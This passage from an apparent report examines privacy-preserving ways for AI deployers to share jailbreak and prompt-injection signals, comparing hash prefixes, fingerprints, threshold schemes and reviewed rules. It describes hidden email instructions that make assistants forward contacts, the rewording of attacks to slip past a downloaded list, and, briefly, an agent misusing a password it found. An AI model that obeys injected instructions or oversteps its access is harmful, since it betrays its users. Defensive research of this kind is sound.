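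A deployer that shares personal data must also protect them, and it needs a suitable contract with any vendor that handles them on its behalf. The EDPB recommends that an organisation keep records of how it anonymised its data and tested the result, and that it repeat the assessment from time to time. A security breach may require a new assessment immediately. If someone stole the secret key that kept a pool's hashes anonymous, records that had been outside the GDPR could become personal data, and those responsible for the pool would have to work out whether to notify regulators and the people affected.

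## How deployers could pool misuse signals

A deployer in a pool checks whether the prompts it receives match attacks on a shared list, and sometimes adds a new attack to that list. If its guardrail sends the pool a query about a prompt, whoever runs the list may learn what a user is typing at that moment. When a deployer contributes a flagged prompt, every member may receive some version of what a user wrote and keep it indefinitely.

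### Checking a prompt against a shared list

Web browsers have faced the first problem since 2008, when Google started Safe Browsing, a list of sites that steal passwords or spread malicious software. Chrome, Firefox and Safari use it, and the blog Educated Guesswork calls it the most widely used list of its kind. In the original version, a browser sent Google the full address of each page it wanted to check, so Google could have recorded people's browsing histories.

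*A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015) examined the version that replaced it, which the Russian search company Yandex had copied. The browser hashes the page's address with SHA-256 and keeps only the first 32 of the 256 bits, called the prefix. It then looks for that prefix in a list it has already downloaded. If the prefix isn't there, the browser treats the page as safe and sends nothing. If it is there, the match may be a coincidence, because many addresses share each prefix, so the browser sends the prefix to Google. Google returns every full hash on its list that begins with that prefix, and the browser checks whether the page's full hash is among them.

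Gerbet and colleagues concluded that shortened hashes, or prefixes, fail to hide visits to small sites and to certain pages on larger ones, although Google said it could not work out the real address from a prefix. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019), a security company's blog post, cites their estimate that each prefix occurs about 14,757 times across the web, so one prefix could come from many addresses. But a browser checks up to eight versions of an address, including the site's home page, and sends every prefix that matches. Apart from other pages on the same site, almost no other address would match the same two prefixes.

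A match can also suggest what kind of page someone visited without identifying the exact page. One of Yandex's lists held almost 100,000 prefixes for pornographic sites, so a request about one of those prefixes suggested that the person was looking at pornography. In a prompt pool, a request that matched a list of sexual or self-harm prompts would similarly suggest what the person had asked about.

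The operator also decides what goes on the list. Gerbet and colleagues point out that Google or Yandex, or a government pressuring them, could add a page to find out who visited it. They found some prefixes that matched no full hash on the list but still made browsers contact the server. An out-of-date list might explain these, but a user could not tell. Similarly, the operator of a prompt list could add the hash of a confidential memo and wait for a guardrail to query it.

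Google has since added a relay to hide who is asking. The browser encrypts its prefixes so that only Google can read them, then sends them through a server run by another company, Fastly (Google, 2024). Fastly removes the user's IP address before passing them on. Neither company alone can link the address to the prefixes, so users depend on the two not combining what they know. According to Google's technical documentation, the relay uses Oblivious HTTP. This is a published standard, so a prompt pool could set up something similar.

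The relay would help users most if the guardrail ran on their own computers. If it runs on the clinic's server, the pool doesn't receive the patient's address even without a relay. A relay would hide the deployer's identity from the pool, but the pool would still receive the same prefix.

### Why shortened hashes suit prompts badly

A hash prefix hides which web page someone visited because thousands of real pages share it. It protects prompts less well because hardly anyone will ever send most of the possible prompts that share a prefix. If a chatbot receives a million different prompts in a day, almost every 32-bit prefix among them will belong to only one prompt. An employer who saw the prefix of a confidential memo among that day's requests could be nearly certain that someone had pasted in the memo.

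If prefixes were shorter, more prompts would share each one, but prompts would also match the downloaded list by chance much more often. The table shows this for an invented list of 100,000 attacks and a million different harmless prompts.

| Prefix length | Harmless prompts the guardrail would ask about | Other prompts sharing a given prompt's prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 23 | 0.0002 |
| 24 bits | 5,900 | 0.06 |
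| 20 bits | 91,000 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 783,000 | 15 |

With 32 bits, the guardrail queries the pool about very few harmless prompts, but each query practically identifies the prompt. Using 16 bits makes each prompt indistinguishable from about 15 others, but the guardrail then has to send the pool some information about most of what its users type.

Services that check for leaked passwords have a related problem. The website Have I Been Pwned lets software send the first 20 bits of a password's hash and receive all the leaked hashes that begin with them. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) found that in some settings, knowing this prefix made an attacker 12 times as effective at guessing the password. The prefix rules out nearly every candidate, and the attacker can then try the most popular of those that remain. An attacker who had the hash prefix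 of a short, common question to a chatbot could guess the question in the same way.

One proposed remedy was to use the username instead of the password to choose which leaked hashes to fetch, so that the request reveals nothing about the password. A guardrail could likewise fetch every listed attack on, say, email tools, regardless of what the prompt said.

### Hiding the list from its members

Some designs protect the list as well as the query. Security teams often exchange indicators of an attack, such as an attacker's IP address, through platforms like the open-source MISP. *Private Sharing of IOCs and Sightings* (van de Kamp et al., 2016) proposes encrypting each entry so that members can detect a listed indicator in their own traffic without being able to read the rest of the list. It also shows how members can report their sightings so that a central party learns only the total for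 each indicator.

Anyone who guesses an indicator can still test the guess. Keyed or deliberately slow hashes make that harder, with the limits described earlier. The risk is more serious for chatbot users than for security teams, because a flagged prompt may well come from someone innocent, whereas identifying an attacker's server doesn't violate anyone's legitimate privacy.

Private set intersection, which finds the entries that two private lists have in common, can help organisations decide whether sharing is worthwhile. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, tested this approach on records of suspicious IP addresses. Before disclosing any data, organisations used cryptographic tools to estimate how much they would gain from working together. This controlled sharing made their predictions of future attackers more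 accurate and reduced false alarms.

Standard private set intersection works well for IP addresses because two organisations attacked from the same address hold identical entries. But if two deployers see the same attack in different words, their entries differ, so it would find no match.

### Downloading the whole list

A guardrail that holds the complete list can check a prompt against it without sending a query to anyone. Educated Guesswork contrasts Safe Browsing with Firefox's list of tracking companies, which the browser downloads in full. The publisher of such a list learns that someone has downloaded it but not what they check against it.

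Size is a weak reason to avoid this. Google's malware and phishing lists contained about 630,000 entries when Gerbet and colleagues studied them. The compressed 32-bit prefixes took up 1.3 megabytes, while the full hashes would have needed about 20. The difference may have mattered for a browser in 2015, but it is trivial for a server that runs a guardrail.

Munirathinam explains that a single publisher signs each release of prompt-shield's feed with a secret key kept offline. Copies go out through a content delivery network, a set of servers that many websites use to distribute files. The prompt-shield software comes with the matching public key and uses it to reject any altered release, so an attacker who broke into the delivery servers still couldn't add a false entry. In July 2026 Munirathinam knew of no other feed of this kind for language model security, although lists of phishing sites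 and malicious software have long used similar methods.

A downloaded list goes out of date between updates. Google was already finding more than 9,500 new malicious websites a day in 2012, and a browser that updated once a day would have missed many of them for hours. A new jailbreak could also spread before the next update.

Attackers can also download the list and change an attack until it no longer matches. Munirathinam tested this on a prompt-shield detector that recognises reworded attacks from a table of interchangeable words. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker used the table to rewrite them, and none afterwards. In a separate test, 20 attacks written to evade another detector all got past it, but prompt-shield's full set of detectors caught all of them. These small tests suggest that a public list is more useful alongside other checks than on its own.

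Downloading the list protects the people whose prompts a guardrail checks, but not those whose prompts are on the list. Anyone who downloads it gets every entry and can study the entries indefinitely. A pool that distributes its list this way must be especially careful about what its members contribute.

### What organisations share today

The safest attacks to share are those that no ordinary user wrote. 0DIN, a Mozilla service, sells a feed of attacks on language models that come from its own researchers and from outsiders who submit them for a reward. Subscribers on paid plans get sample prompts, the models' answers, an explanation of why each attack worked, and detection rules that combine keywords, meaning and a language model's judgement. Submitters expect others to read their attacks, so the feed can include the full text without exposing a flagged user. However, 0DIN depends on someone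 finding and submitting an attack, which may happen long after criminals have started using it.

The largest AI companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced the arrangement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats to models (including information about possible attackers), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies.

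The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what recipients may do with shared information. For example, they may use it to improve safeguards and test their models. They may also profile "threat actors", but only for safety and security. The brief describes legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it mentions none that protect users' data.

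The members may have such rules and keep them confidential. The omission matters more for profiles of attackers than for collections of jailbreaks. A collection of jailbreaks need not contain anything about a user if staff have removed the surrounding conversation, but a profile describes a person or group, and a mistaken one could follow an innocent user from one company to five others. The agreement reduces this risk by covering only severe dangers, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, rather than everything a guardrail flags. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* lists the wider problem of monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open research question.

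In August 2026, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose rules are still being worked out. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, writes that members would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI systems to the exchange, which would analyse them and might publish tests and detection rules. The draft principles include telling affected organisations promptly, preventing any single vendor from controlling the findings, and respecting existing legal obligations. As Muncaster reports them, they don't specify what to remove from a report to protect a user.

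Two older programmes differ in how much information about users they share. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) keeps a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, which technology companies use to find copies on their own platforms. Its members share the hashes, but not the files or the details of whoever posted them. Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, also lets companies share information tied to accounts, such as usernames and email addresses. The Tech Coalition says that these signals are not proof of abuse, and that each company must review them under its own policies before acting.

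Companies in Lantern have a strong reason to share account details, because offenders move between platforms and may never post a known image. Most guardrail flags don't justify sharing those details. A deployer needs to recognise a jailbreak, which it can usually do without knowing who used it elsewhere.

The US government has planned a centre for sharing information about AI threats but set up a body with a different purpose. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, modelled on the centres through which companies in other industries warn each other about attacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in February 2026 that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date. In *Leverage Existing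 ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, had argued against starting from scratch.

A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, collects flaws that AI tools find in software. It was receiving information by July, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A report of a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital without describing any patient, so Gold Eagle offers little guidance on sharing prompts, which can contain personal details.

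The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows US companies to share information about cyberattacks and protects them from some lawsuits over it. The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Its requirement that companies remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat would lapse along with the legal protection.

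### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

Gill presents BinaryShield's noisy fingerprints as the counterpart of antivirus signatures, the hashes and other patterns from malicious files that antivirus companies have shared for decades. A similar pool for prompts seems like the obvious next step.

A malicious program usually contains little about the person who receives it. Thousands of victims may get the same file, so one company can publish the file's hash to protect others without revealing anything about the victims. A prompt, however, is something a person wrote or was reading, and the guardrail may have flagged it by mistake.

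Rewording a prompt is also much easier than changing a program. A malware author must make sure an altered program still runs, although software can automate some of this. Anyone can reword a prompt, and the model will probably interpret the new version correctly. Exact hashes still catch jailbreaks that people copy word for word, as many did in WildChat.

Some failures may leave nothing to match. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the failures of AI agents often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". If an agent misuses a password it came across during an ordinary task, the cause may not be any particular prompt. A useful report would describe the agent's behaviour and the permissions that made it possible, which a hash can't do.

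Munirathinam's results show the same limit for fixed patterns. Prompt-shield's pattern-matching detectors caught about 92% of attacks that openly told a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler instructions that were hidden in documents and lacked the usual telltale words. Antivirus-style signatures would therefore protect deployers best against the crudest attacks.

### One attack seen by three deployers

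The published designs differ most clearly when applied to the same case. Suppose an attacker sends emails with hidden instructions telling AI assistants to forward the recipient's contacts. The clinic receives one of these emails, and the parcel company receives 40 others with the same instructions. A debt adviser receives a reworded version. On the same day, the clinic's guardrail wrongly flags the patient's message about an HIV test.

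The pool should warn all three about the attack without exposing the patient. For simplicity, suppose each guardrail can separate the hidden instructions from the rest of the email. Otherwise, it would have to hash whole emails, and no exact hashes would match because the 41 emails differ, even though their hidden instructions are the same.

| Design | What members learn | What could leak about the patient | Whom the patient must trust | Does it link the reworded version? | Can it warn of an attack seen once? |
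|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed pattern | How the attack works and a rule for catching it | Details that the reviewer fails to remove | The clinic's reviewer and the publisher | Yes, if the rule is general enough | Yes |
| Keyed hash | That the clinic and the parcel company saw the same text | That someone sent a text a member already has | The key holder and the pool's operator | No | Only if exact copies follow |
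| Noisy fingerprint | That all three probably saw similar texts | The topic and perhaps some of the wording | Every recipient | Usually | Yes |
| Report readable after three deployers send it | Nothing readable yet | That one sealed report matches no other | Two servers that must not work together | No | No |

With human-reviewed patterns, a reviewer at the clinic reads both flagged texts, discards the patient's message and writes a rule describing the email's hidden instructions in general terms. A publisher tests the rule, signs it and sends it to every deployer. The rule could still include the clinic's name or a patient's details if the reviewer copied too much of the email, so the publisher should check for those too.

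The main drawback is the time reviewing takes. In the earlier example, a guardrail flagged 10,890 of a million prompts, and reading them for one minute each would take more than 180 hours. Staff would also read nearly 10,000 harmless messages. A language model could do some of the sorting, but the Cliopatra experiments showed that model-written summaries can keep a person's age, gender and illness, so a person should still check anything that leaves the clinic.

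Keyed hashes need no reviewer, and they quickly show that the clinic and the parcel company have received the same text. But nobody can tell from a hash whether the text was an attack, and the patient's message would be hashed too.

Of the four options, noisy fingerprints are the best at automatically connecting the debt adviser's version with the other two. But the patient would lose some privacy, because their fingerprint would also preserve much of their message's meaning. Gill designed the fingerprints for services within one organisation, and three unrelated companies would have no shared security team to stop one of them from studying the patient's fingerprint.

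Threshold reports protect the patient's privacy best, but they also prevent the pool from opening the attack reports. Only two deployers have sent identical text, which is below the threshold, and the adviser's version counts separately because its text is different. A threshold of two would reveal the attack instructions, but also any harmless text that two deployers had flagged.

Counting deployers instead of users would keep a memo sealed even if 35 employees of one company pasted it into the company's assistant, because it would count only once. The pool would need to verify its members, though, because someone could pose as two extra deployers to open a report.

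Human-reviewed patterns seem the best default for a pool of separate companies. They can cover reworded attacks and need only one sighting, and the original prompts stay with the deployers that received them. The other designs would be more useful for deciding what to review. If keyed hashes showed that the clinic and the parcel company had seen the same text, each could ask its own staff to read its copy. The patient's message would match nothing, so nobody would need to read it.

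That combination would miss an attack that only one deployer had seen, so reviewers would still have to sample unmatched prompts. It would also keep the main weakness of keyed hashes, because a member could still submit a text to find out whether someone else had sent it. Members could reduce this risk by limiting queries and deleting unmatched codes after a few days.

A deployer in the EU would also have to consider whether any code or fingerprint it shared was personal data for the recipients. Sharing a general rule that contained no user's words would be much easier to justify.

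### False reports and wrongly listed users

Deployers that pool misuse signals can spread mistakes as efficiently as warnings. Suppose 100 deployers adopt a rule that wrongly matches one in 1,000 harmless prompts, and each receives a million harmless prompts a day. Together they would flag 100,000 of them daily, and if they reported those flags back to the pool, other members might mistake them for a large attack.

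False positives tend to fall on particular groups. When Munirathinam tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style, it flagged two of four harmless wiki pages because they switched from a bulleted list to ordinary paragraphs. A pool that distributed this detector would cause the same false positives for every company that keeps its manuals in that format.

People can also submit false reports on purpose. Someone who wanted to disrupt health chatbots could report "Can you get HIV from kissing?" as an attack. If the pool held exact hashes, members would block only that wording, but they couldn't read the entry to see that the question was harmless. If it held fingerprints, they might block a whole family of similar questions. A threshold would stop a single false report but not reports from a group of fake members, who could also outvote honest ones in a network like HiveFence,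 where agents vote on new patterns.

A human reviewer would probably reject the HIV question immediately, which is another reason to use readable patterns. But a reviewer can make mistakes or take bribes, and a digital signature doesn't help with either, because it only shows who approved a rule. A deployer can protect itself by first running each new rule on its own traffic without blocking anything, then checking what the rule would have stopped.

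Contributors' anonymity makes bad entries harder to remove. If a pool's operators discover that a member has been sending false reports, they will want to withdraw everything that member sent. This requires a record of who sent each entry, which could also reveal that a particular clinic had contributed a particular prompt. The operators could give each contributor a random code and have a separate organisation hold the list of names. This would allow withdrawals without telling every member where an entry came from.

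Wrongly listing an account or IP address does more lasting harm than wrongly listing a phrase. When a phrase is listed by mistake, it blocks one request, which the user can usually reword. But someone whose account or IP address is listed, perhaps because a relative on the same internet connection tried a jailbreak, could have trouble on several services at once. If each service treated the listing as proof of misuse and reported its own block to the pool, a single mistake would soon look like several independent reports.

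Hashing makes such a mistake harder to correct. The person can't search a list of codes for their name, and a deployer that receives only a code and a category can't explain what the person is supposed to have done. If the pool has kept no original text, as privacy would normally require, it may have no evidence to settle an appeal. Deployers that have downloaded the list may also keep using the entry after the pool deletes it.

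A pool can avoid most of this by listing attacks instead of people. If it has to list accounts, it should treat each listing as a reason to investigate, as Lantern does, not as proof of misuse. Every entry should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence. The deployer that reported an account should keep enough of a record, under its own privacy rules, to answer the person it accused.
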